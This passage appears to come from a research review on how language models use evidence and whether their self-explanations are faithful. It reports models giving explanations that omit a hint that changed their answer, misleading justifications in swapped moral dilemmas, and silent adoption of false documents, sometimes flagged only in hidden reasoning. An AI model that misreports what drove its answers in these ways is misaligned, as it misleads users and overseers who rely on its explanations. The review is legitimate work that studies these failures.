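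6. Repeat everything. Orth and colleagues ran each prompt five times. Holliday and colleagues asked a question up to 20 times and stopped early if the first 10 answers were identical, or the first 5 for the more expensive models.

Some failures disappear by chance when a test is repeated. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting each item wrong on any run. If a tester reruns 26 failures with the same wording, the model will get about 21 right. A tester who had changed the wording would wrongly credit the new prompt. Testers should therefore compare repeated runs of the old wording with repeated runs of the new one.

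### A worked example

Suppose a model fails 40 of the 200 items in a crossed test. The testers re-mark those 40 outputs and find 14 in which the model gave the right answer but the parser recorded a different one. They then run each of the remaining 26 items ten times with the original wording and ten times with a clearer one. On 11 of them, the model is usually wrong with the original wording and usually right with the clearer one. It gets the other 15 wrong with both wordings, even though it gets the separate premises right. Its answers to those 15 also don't change when the evidence is swapped.

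| Cause (illustrative) | Items | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring failure | 14 | 7% |
| Interpretation failure | 11 | 5.5% |
| Reasoning failure | 15 | 7.5% |
| All recorded failures | 40 | 20% |

Fewer than half of the recorded failures were failures of reasoning. The 7.5% rate is uncertain because the test had only 200 items, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 12%. The testers should also count the 15 reasoning failures separately in each cell. If 12 of them are in the two cells where evidence conflicts with prior belief, the model still has a clear weakness there.

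The 160 recorded successes need the same checks, because a model can misread the question and still give the correct answer. In the fact-checking study, a model that labelled every claim "supported" would have been correct on 929 of the 1,738 claims, or 53%. In a crossed test, the most suspect successes are those where the evidence agrees with the model's prior belief.

Checking only the failures can never raise the failure rate. Suppose the testers also re-mark the 160 successes and find 6 wrong answers that the parser had recorded as right, all of which stay wrong with the clearer wording. In another 8 items, the model was right with the original wording but is usually wrong with the clearer one, and the other checks again point to its reasoning. That makes 15 + 6 + 8 = 29 reasoning failures in 200 items, or 14.5%, almost double the 7.5% from checking the failures alone.

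## Whether explanations report the evidence that moved the answer

To find out what an answer depended on, a tester has to rewrite the evidence and run the prompt again. Asking the model why it gave that answer, as most users do, is much easier, but the reply helps only if it is a faithful explanation, meaning one that names what influenced the answer.

### Three properties that can come apart

Suppose a prompt asks whether a fuse blew and says that an electrician found the fuse intact and that a neighbour doubts the fuse was the cause. The model answers "no" and explains why. Such cases can differ in whether the explanation mentions the electrician's finding, whether the answer depends on that finding, and whether the explanation is faithful. The answer depends on the finding if it would have been "yes" had the electrician reported a burnt fuse. In the invented cases below, only one of the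 two remarks affected the answer.

| What moved the answer | Explanation | Mentions the finding | Answer depends on the finding | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | "The fuse was intact." | Yes | No | No |
| The electrician | "The neighbour doubts it was the fuse." | No | Yes | No |
| The neighbour | "The neighbour doubts it was the fuse." | No | No | Yes |
| The electrician | "The fuse was intact, but I went by the neighbour." | Yes | Yes | No |
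| The electrician | "The fuse was intact." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the answer depends on the finding, a faithful explanation has to mention it. Apart from that, mention, dependence and faithfulness can occur in any combination. A tester can check for a mention by reading the output, and for dependence by swapping the evidence. Testing faithfulness requires both checks, because the tester has to compare what the explanation names with what changes the answer. The groundedness ratings in Mouchel and colleagues' study covered only the check for a mention.

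An early paper, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022), has the same gap. It compares explanations with the supplied text and with the answer, but neither comparison shows what the answer depended on. On simple made-up puzzles, when OpenAI's InstructGPT answered first and then explained, 95% of its explanations implied the answer it had given, but only 52% were true to the text. In a question about a manga series, the passage said the right series had 24 volumes and another had 64, and the explanation used 64. On the puzzles, whether the explanation was true to the text matched whether the answer was correct 90% of the time, so a false explanation was a good sign that the answer was wrong.

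### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

A counterfactual test of faithfulness changes the input and checks whether the explanation reflects the change. In a 2023 version, the tester inserts a word into the question. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, because that mentions every word, whether or not it affected the answer.

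The correlational version fixes this by also counting the words that made no difference. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, write the two measures and a simpler third one roughly as follows:

- counterfactual test = share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions
- correlational test = correlation between mention (1 or 0) and the size of the change in the model's probabilities
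- phi version = correlation between mention (1 or 0) and whether the answer changed (1 or 0)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester inserts 1,000 words.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 60 | 40 |
| Answer stayed the same | 270 | 630 |

The counterfactual test gives 60/100 = 0.60, which looks respectable. The phi version gives:

(60 × 630 − 40 × 270) / √(100 × 900 × 330 × 670) ≈ 0.19

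The second score is much lower because the explanations also mention 30% of the words that had no effect.

Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models from eight families, half of them with chat training, on 20,000 insertions for each of three sets of commonsense questions. The phi version accounted for 92% of the variation in the full correlational scores, and the original counterfactual test for 6%. So one could predict little about how models rank on the correlational test from how they rank on the original. Larger models scored higher on the correlational measures. The Qwen 2.5 models tested came in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

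Chat training had no consistent effect, since models with it did best on one set of questions and models without it did best on another. Much of the difference came from the length of the explanations, because longer ones mention more of the words that affected the answer and more of those that didn't.

The test looks for the inserted word or another form of it, so it misses paraphrases. The inserted words are random adjectives and adverbs chosen to sound natural in the sentence, and they are rarely evidence in the way an electrician's report is. A low score may therefore understate how well a model explains decisions that rest on more substantial evidence.

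Training can raise faithfulness scores. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained chat models on one-word explanations that a separate method had selected as likely to be faithful. Faithfulness improved on all three tasks, and there were signs of improvement in longer explanations and on tasks not used in training.

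### Predicting the next answer from the last explanation

An explanation should also help a reader predict how the model will answer similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with pairs of real cases that differed in one or two details. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then guesses the first model's answer for a similar patient, perhaps an older one, once without the explanation and once with it.

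normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82, they remove 0.07 / 0.25 = 28% of its errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that explanations contain some information about the particular model that wrote them, not just general knowledge about heart disease.

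Explanations can also mislead. For each model, the researchers counted the pairs in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. The share was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

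Most of the misleading explanations don't fit the idea that models hide their social biases. In the income task, they were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, and no more common than usual when they differed in sex, race or age. Each model also answered each case only once, so a borderline answer could have changed by chance.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that both people and judge models predicted a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions better when they had its explanation. Accuracy rose by an average of about 31 percentage points for a weak judge model and 15 for a strong one. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before it. Some of the weak judge's improvement may have come from guessing more often, since judges could decline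 to guess and its accuracy without explanations was only 41% on one kind of question, below the 50% expected by chance.

An explanation can pass a prediction test by naming only one of several influences on the answer, so these gains are evidence that the explanations are partly faithful but don't show that they are complete.

### Counterfactuals that models write for themselves

A model may also explain an answer by describing what would have changed it: "If the electrician had found the fuse burnt through, I would have answered yes." This predicts the model's answer in another cell of a crossed test, so a tester can check it by running that cell.

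Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models to answer a question, then to rewrite it so that they would give a specified answer. They gave the rewritten question back to the same model in a new conversation. In one maths problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple its weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans are added, and gummy worms double the total. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly gave the final weight as 16 pounds. When asked to rewrite the problem so that it would answer 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to that version is 22, but the model answered 26.

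The table shows how often four of the models gave the target answer to their own rewritten questions. In the last column, the earlier conversation was still in the prompt.

| Model | Film reviews | Income | School maths | School maths, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 67% | 13% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98% | 53% | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99% | 100% | 6% | 85% |
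| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 34% | 3% | 54% |

The maths results are the weakest evidence about explanation because the models had to answer without writing out their working, so a failure may come from bad arithmetic in either step. The income task, where the model guesses whether someone earns more than $50,000, requires no calculation, yet three of the four models still often failed to change their own answer. The last column shows how the test's design can mislead, since a model can simply repeat the target number if it is still in the prompt.

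A rewritten question that does change the answer may still explain very little. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) collected each model's answer to every case in a small grid, such as every combination of age and education, so they knew the smallest edit that would change the answer. The edits made by OpenAI's o3 always changed its answer, but they were much larger than necessary. To get a house price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the grid, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. Readers learn nothing about o3 from that choice, because most people would already expect such a house to be expensive.

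When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average success across seven models fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable answers can't explain this, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91% of its failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question.

These failures don't contradict the prediction test, in which explanations were useful. A model may correctly report that age raised its estimate of heart disease and still be wrong about the age at which its answer changes. So in a crossed test, an explanation may identify which evidence to swap, but researchers still need to make the swap.

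*Counter-Hypothesis Generation* (Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues, 2026) sets the opposite task, in which someone else changes the evidence and the model has to write a new plausible hypothesis. If the fuse turns out to be intact, for instance, the model has to suggest another cause of the power cut that fits the rest of the story. The researchers compared hypotheses by o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with a human expert's and found notable limitations in both models. This task is harder than choosing "yes" or "no" because the model has to drop the old explanation and also come up with a new one, and a poor result could come from failing at either.

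### What word overlap with another classifier can show

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared a model's explanations with evidence chosen by a separate program. DeepSeek-R1 classified film reviews, news items and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each answer. Patil trained simple classifiers on the same kinds of text. These give every word a weight for each label, which shows, for example, whether a word in a review counts towards or against "positive". Patil then checked how many of the five strongest words on each side appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

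| Average share of words mentioned | Supporting words, right answers | Supporting words, wrong answers | Opposing words, right answers | Opposing words, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| News | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations mentioned fewer supporting words and more opposing ones. Patil calls this the support-contra asymmetry. It held with two kinds of simple classifier and with three or seven words instead of five.

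The asymmetry could arise even if DeepSeek-R1's explanations always cited words in favour of its own answer, including when that answer was wrong, because Patil's procedure sorts words by whether they support the simple classifier's label. Suppose a review praises a "brilliant" cast and complains of a "dull" plot, and the simple classifier correctly labels it negative. "Dull" then counts as supporting and "brilliant" as opposing. If DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels the review positive and cites "brilliant", the score records an opposing word, although the word supports the model's answer.

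The overlap shows that explanations refer to words with predictive value, and that the explanations differ when the answer is wrong. It can't show that those words moved DeepSeek-R1's answer, because the weights come from another program. Patil acknowledges this and describes the measure as alignment with an outside baseline, not direct faithfulness. The measure also misses synonyms, such as "boring" for "dull".

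For the news items, he did test whether the answers depended on particular words, by deleting words and asking again. Accuracy was 85.4% after he deleted random words, 84.8% after he deleted supporting words and 87.7% after he deleted opposing ones. The opposing words had some effect on the answers. But these are averages over thousands of items, so the explanation of any one answer may still have named the wrong word.

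### When the explanation leaves out an influence

Much of the evidence that explanations are unfaithful comes from tests that use hints. A tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the answer changes to C, the hint must have influenced it. The tester then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this test with three small models. When the answer changed, the reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. When the hint was hidden in the formatting of the prompt, almost none of the reasoning mentioned it.

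This explanation can be called unfaithful because it leaves out the hint that changed the model's answer, so the reader can't discount the hint's influence. If the explanation defends C entirely from the facts of the question, the reader will also expect the model to choose C without the hint, which it doesn't.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A model's calculation involves very many interacting influences, so any short account must omit most of them. They support this with three experiments.

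First, they substituted three dots for the reasoning that had failed the hint test. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the written reasoning had affected those answers.

Second, they sampled many explanations for each question and measured how often at least one of *k* mentioned the hint. For the professor's opinion, this rose to almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 samples, though it stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. They take the rise as a sign that the hint shaped the reasoning all along and that a single explanation often had no room for it. But the figure has to rise with *k*. If each explanation mentions the hint with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

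chance of at least one mention in *k* explanations = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.13 and *k* = 16, the result is 0.89. A model that omits the hint seven times out of eight would therefore score very well, even though a user who reads one explanation would usually not learn of the hint. The figure hardly rose for hints in the formatting, which matches the formula when *p* is close to zero.

The third experiment is the most informative. It separates two routes by which a hint could raise the probability of the hinted answer:

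- direct effect: add the hint to the prompt, but keep the reasoning that the model wrote without it
- indirect effect: leave the hint out, but substitute the reasoning that the model wrote with it

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the substituted reasoning never mentioned the hint. So the reasoning influenced the answer, rather than just being added after the model had settled on one.

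This shows that the reasoning helped to produce the answer, but not that it named what had produced it. Suppose the neighbour's doubt leads a model to write a one-sided paragraph about the reliability of modern fuses, and the paragraph leads it to answer "no". The paragraph influenced the answer but doesn't tell the reader about the neighbour. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the stated reasons false. But if a faithful explanation has to name what influenced the answer, leaving out the thing that changed it is a serious omission. It seems better to report separately whether the stated reasons affected the answer and whether they include the influence that the tester introduced.

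The researchers' judge model found only 31% of the mentions that people found, which adds some uncertainty. The first experiment gave similar results when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

### Disclosing a conflict with prior knowledge

An explanation can name the right evidence but omit that this evidence changed the model's answer, which the reader needs to know. For example, "According to the article, the answer is C" may be faithful, but the reader can't tell from it that the model would have answered A without the article.

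*Choosing a Side is not Enough* measured how often models disclose a conflict between a supplied document and the answer they would give without it. The researchers used only questions that five recent models reliably answered correctly on their own. They then gave the models a document that argued for a wrong answer and asked them to choose an answer and justify it in two to four sentences. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. GPT-5.4 flagged it far more often than the other four models.

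Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, flagged the conflict substantially more often in the reasoning before the answer than in the justification. Chat services often hide that reasoning, so users would miss a warning that appeared only there. Claude Sonnet 5 did the opposite, flagging the conflict more often in the justification.

The researchers distinguish silent adoption, where a model follows the document without flagging a conflict, from flagged adoption, where it flags the conflict but still follows the document. Silent adoption was more common. Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep their original answer, although this doesn't prove that flagging it helped them do so.

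In a second experiment, users asked for help with realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, and supplied the false document as source material. Nearly all responses flagged the document when it was one of the least plausible, but only about a quarter did when it was one of the most plausible. Users therefore got the fewest warnings about the errors they were least likely to notice themselves. Nobody had told the models to report disagreements, so an explicit instruction might raise these rates substantially.

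### Whether a fluent explanation is evidence of reasoning

Some researchers think these tests start from a mistaken picture of what a model does. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that models are stochastic at their core and only appear to perform abduction, which is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In one of their examples, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. A model suggests that he slipped, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and then judges slipping plausible because of the spill. On their account, the model has produced the sort of text that people write when they weigh possibilities, without weighing them itself, and it has no way to check which one is true.

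They consider the objection that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. They reply that a model may have been trained on many similar problems, and that a small change to a problem can make it fail where a person would adapt.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it is dangerous to call the text models write before they answer a "reasoning trace", because the name leads people to treat the text as a view of how the model reached its answer. According to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. He compares the text to mumbling that jogs the memory, where the exact words hardly matter. His working hypothesis is that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning,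 which he calls approximate retrieval.

Written reasoning affects the answer in at least some tasks. In Li, Wu and colleagues' coin test, models that miscounted the tosses in their written reasoning gave answers that followed the wrong total. Quanta Magazine also reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. That makes it harder to argue that models succeed only on familiar problems. Kambhampati welcomes the result but disputes the usual account of how models get such results, and a correct proof doesn't show whether that account is right.

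A crossed test shows only that the answer depends on the evidence, as it did when Windisch's team reversed the results of cancer trials. This dependence is consistent with much of what Floridi and colleagues say about the mechanism, because a program that predicts each word from the whole prompt can give different answers when the evidence in the prompt differs. But it means that the evidence can decide the answer even if the process is entirely statistical.

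Dependence on the evidence is a fairly weak property. A program that searched for the word "intact" would also change its answer when the fuse was burnt, but it would fail if the same sentence were relevant to one question and irrelevant to another.

### Reading the bearing of evidence from a model's internal state

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) tests the numbers inside the model instead of its explanation. Each of its 49 pairs repeats the same evidence word for word and changes only the question. In one example, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade maths before one group received a treatment. This supports comparing their sixth-grade maths results afterwards, but it doesn't address ninth-grade maths. The right label is therefore "favours" when the question is about sixth-grade maths and "wrong target" when it is about ninth-grade maths.

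The researchers trained a linear classifier on 144 separate prompts to predict the label from the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. A pair counted only if both labels were right. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source of the labels | Pairs recovered, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the internal state | 21 |
| The same, with the evidence removed from the prompt | 0 |
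| The same, with only the evidence in the prompt | 0 |
| The model's own highest-scoring answer | 4 |
| Classifier on the model's scores for the four possible answers | 8 |

The same method recovered 21 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 18 for Llama-3.1-8B. The third row had to be zero, because the two prompts in a pair are identical without the question. The second row is more useful, since it shows that the classifier couldn't get both labels right from the questions alone. The classifier also recovered 21 pairs when Kong and Li left out all training examples of the type of evidence being tested, so it hadn't just learned a template for each type.

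The gap between 21 and 4 suggests that some information about how the evidence bore on the question was present in the model's internal state but didn't reach its answer. If so, an explanation could also leave out information that the model had. But the classifier had 144 labelled examples to learn from and used far more numbers than the four answer scores, so part of the gap may reflect what the classifier learned. The classifier also failed to recover more than half of the pairs.

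Kong and Li don't claim that the model uses this information when it answers. Testing that would require altering the relevant part of the internal state and checking whether the answer changed to match. Li, Wu and colleagues did something similar when they inserted a prediction about a coin into their models' activations.

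## What the tests show across model families, sizes and reasoning modes

A model family is a series of models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen. Models from different families usually differ in size, training, release date and reasoning mode, so it's hard to attribute a difference in their results on a test of evidence to one developer's better method. For example, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Failing to Falsify* that Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered a hidden rule in 73% of games and GPT-4o in only 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out about a year later and, unlike GPT-4o, reasons at length before it answers. Either difference could explain the gap, so we can learn little from it about Google and OpenAI.

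To isolate the effect of one factor, researchers need models that differ only in that factor. Size and written reasoning are the easiest to separate, because some developers release a model in several sizes and some models let users switch reasoning on or off. Researchers can't change the family while keeping the training the same, because model families differ largely in how their developers train them.

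### What a fair comparison requires

Every model should answer the same items, so that none gets an easier set and real differences are easier to detect. In an invented example, Model C has an average evidence effect of 0.62 over 200 hypotheses and Model D has 0.55. If the effect varies between hypotheses with a standard deviation of 0.5, each average has a 95% interval of about ±0.07, so the intervals overlap. But both models probably have small effects on many of the same hypotheses. If their effects correlate at 0.8, the difference of 0.07 has an interval from about 0.03 to 0.11, so Model C probably does respond more to evidence. If the models had answered different hypotheses, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.17.

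As with a single model, the tester should use evidence effects instead of raw accuracy, report the share of valid answers and run each prompt several times.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, the model received up to 16 published results from related experiments and gave a new probability after each one. The researchers measured each update as a change in log odds, a measure that doesn't depend on the prior. They calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole hypotheses, since a model's answers about the same hypothesis aren't independent.

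On average, every model updated in the right direction after supporting and opposing results, but by the wrong amount. The researchers calculated a slope by comparing the updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large. Qwen3-30B without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had higher slopes, but still below 1. Overall, their probabilities were not significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time. As in Imran and colleagues' test, random variation may partly explain the low slopes.

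### Discovering a hidden rule

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The model receives three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers and learns whether they fit, up to 45 times. It therefore chooses its own evidence, as the scientific agents did. Suppose the rule is "increasing numbers" and the model guesses "even numbers". If it tests 4, 6, 8, it learns that they fit the rule, which is consistent with its wrong guess, whereas learning that 1, 3, 5 also fit would refute the guess because they are odd.

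The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of eleven set-ups. Each played 80 games based on 16 rules. Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini reached 78% when also advised to consider counter-examples.

One version of the advice was to test something opposite in some respect to the previous example. The other was to look for two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. Jhaveri and colleagues report that advice raised average success from 42% to 56%, but these figures match the averages for only the six set-ups with reasoning. In the other five, average success was 19% without advice, 25% with the advice to test opposites and 13% with the two-rule advice.

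The measure of confirmation bias was the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess divided by the number that fitted it. Set-ups with a higher ratio tended to succeed more often. But when Qwen3-32B reasoned first, its success rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so a higher ratio can't explain that improvement. The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias, because a test that fits the guess still refutes it if the answer is no.

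### Hidden causes and the predictions drawn from them

BayesBench, the set of tests that includes Samanta and colleagues' coin flips, also tests models with film ratings. The model receives each film's average rating from each of four types of viewer. It then sees up to 50 ratings from a new viewer and gives probabilities for the viewer's type and for their rating of another film. The researchers replaced titles and genres with neutral labels to prevent the model from relying on what it knows about films.

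The table compares the model's probabilities with those of a Bayesian reasoner. A score of 0 means they match exactly, and 100 means they don't overlap at all.

| Model | Error about the viewer's type | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

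In both families, the largest model was the best at inferring the type and the worst at predicting the rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty turning what they infer about a viewer into accurate predictions. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. If a model correctly expects about four stars but gives that rating nearly all the probability, its error is large. The models were also given only average ratings, while the Bayesian reasoner had the full spread, so some error was unavoidable.

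A test with patients gave a similar result. Larger models were better at recognising whether a patient was exaggerating or playing down symptoms, and they identified emergencies almost perfectly. But even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the seven models classified 54% to 95% of cases that were urgent but not emergencies as emergencies. All seven models date from 2024, and the researchers read the models' probabilities directly, without letting them reason first.

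Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems with two causes and one effect. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Suppose either a blown fuse or a squirrel can cut the power. During a power cut, learning that the fuse blew should make the squirrel less likely, because the fuse already accounts for what happened. Psychologists call this explaining away, and its size is an evidence effect:

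explaining away = P(squirrel given a power cut and an intact fuse) − P(squirrel given a power cut and a blown fuse)

The students' average was about 0.1, and most models' was much higher. This doesn't prove that the models reasoned better, because the problems didn't specify how common the causes were or how reliably they worked. Dettki and colleagues fitted the answers with a standard formula. If both causes have the same strength *m*, it simplifies to:

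P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*)^(number of causes present)

Here *b* is the chance that the effect happens without either cause. The table applies the formula to three invented sets of assumptions, with each cause present half the time.

| Assumption | *m* | *b* | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated causes always work, and there are no others | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The stated causes usually work, and others are rare | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
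| The stated causes often fail, and others are common | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

A person who made the last assumption could reason perfectly and still show an effect close to the students' average. The students' answers fit a larger role for unmentioned causes than most models' answers did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash came close to the first row. Dettki and colleagues point out that the prompt didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes. The students also treated one cause as evidence about the other, which most models didn't do. The ambiguity about unmentioned causes can't justify this, because the problems described the two causes as independent.

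The researchers also replaced the causes' names with random letters and digits, added irrelevant text, and asked for answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers hardly changed across the eight combinations of these conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave much steadier answers when it reasoned first.

### Arguments and suppositions

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political studies with seven models from five families, released between late 2023 and early 2025. People in the original studies read about policies such as oil drilling, with prompts that encouraged them either to be accurate or to think about their party's position. The models' average opinions barely correlated with people's, and none of the positive correlations was significant after correcting for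 the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence about how models use arguments, because the researchers didn't give the models a party to be loyal to.

The models' opinions didn't always follow their own ratings of the arguments. In a study on oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposed US immigration law, they tended to rate the arguments against drilling as stronger than those for it, yet reading the arguments tended to increase their support for drilling. With the DREAM Act, they tended to rate the arguments in favor as stronger, yet their support tended to fall. Their support for the act may have started so high that it could only fall. In a study on tax cuts and an education bill, the opinions of six of the seven models closely followed their ratings of the arguments.

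Missing answers also affected the comparison between models. GPT-4o mini had the highest average correlation with people, 0.28, but that average excludes the drilling and immigration study, where it gave too few usable opinions. Four of the five models with enough answers in that study had negative correlations. On the two studies with results for all seven models, Qwen2.5-7B came first with 0.24 and GPT-4o mini second with 0.17.

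Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *The Illusion of What If*, all from 2026 except Qwen3-Max (2025). Their WhatIfBench test has 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. These conditional prompts give no evidence for or against their suppositions, so they can't measure the effect of evidence. A judge model checked whether each answer supported its own causal claims and covered the main mechanisms.

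GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.1), Gemini 3.1 Pro (56.3), DeepSeek V4 Pro (55.1), Qwen3-Max (52.3) and GLM-5.1 (52.0). Of the answers that scored below 60, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's strayed from the supposition, compared with 30% to 39% for the other models. A judge from another family gave the same ranking, but the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek shrank from 1.2 points to 0.1. The scores measure how coherent and complete an answer is, not whether its causal claims are true.

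### The studies side by side

These studies used different items and measures, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

| Study | Models and release years | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windisch | 3 leading models, 2025 | Cancer trials with reversed results | At least 95% correct |
| Sadhu and colleagues | 9 models, 2024–2026 | New facts about invented things | Most did worse when a fact weakened a "yes" |
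| Ríos-García and colleagues | 3 models, 2024–2025 | Results of the agents' own experiments | Some evidence unused in 68% of sampled traces |
| Imran and colleagues | Five families without chat training, from GPT-2 (2019) to Qwen 2.5 (2024) | Short remarks | Larger models more coherent |
| Li and colleagues | 9 open models, 2024–2026, and 3 closed ones, 2026 | Coin tosses | Size didn't correct the weights, but written reasoning usually did |
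| Filbry and colleagues | 5 open models, 2024–2026, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Experiments with stated probabilities | Nearly exact with reasoning, poor without |
| Igoe and colleagues | Qwen3, 2025, and 2 leading models, 2026 | Published biology results | Right direction, but updates too large |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | 8 models, 2024–2025 | Answers to tests the model chose | 6% to 73% success without advice |
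| Samanta and colleagues | 7 open models, 2024 | Coin flips, ratings and symptoms | Size helped with hidden causes, but not reliably with predictions |
| Dettki and colleagues | More than 20 models, including some from 2023 and 2025 | Presence or absence of causes and effects | Most explained away more than people did |
| Pate and colleagues | 7 models, 2023–2025 | Political arguments | Opinions didn't follow people's |
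| Wang and colleagues | 6 leading models, 2025–2026 | A supposition without evidence | Scores from 52 to 65 out of 100 |

### Separating size from written reasoning

Jhaveri and colleagues made the most direct comparison by testing three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. They also used a second game, in which the model must work out which objects switch on a machine and how they combine. The table shows success rates without advice.

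| Model | Number rule, direct | Number rule, with reasoning | Machine, direct | Machine, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 11% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 25% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 64% | 57% |

Success rose with size in every column. Reasoning helped in five of the six comparisons. The exception, a difference between 64% and 57%, could be chance, since the uncertainty on that difference is about 10 points with 192 machine games. The uncertainty is larger with 80 number games.

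Reasoning can make up for a large difference in model size. In *MuSeToM* (2026), which tests belief revision with written sensory cues, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-8B's accuracy on two-option questions from 52% to 70%. GPT-4o also scored 70% when it answered directly, and 77% when it reasoned first.

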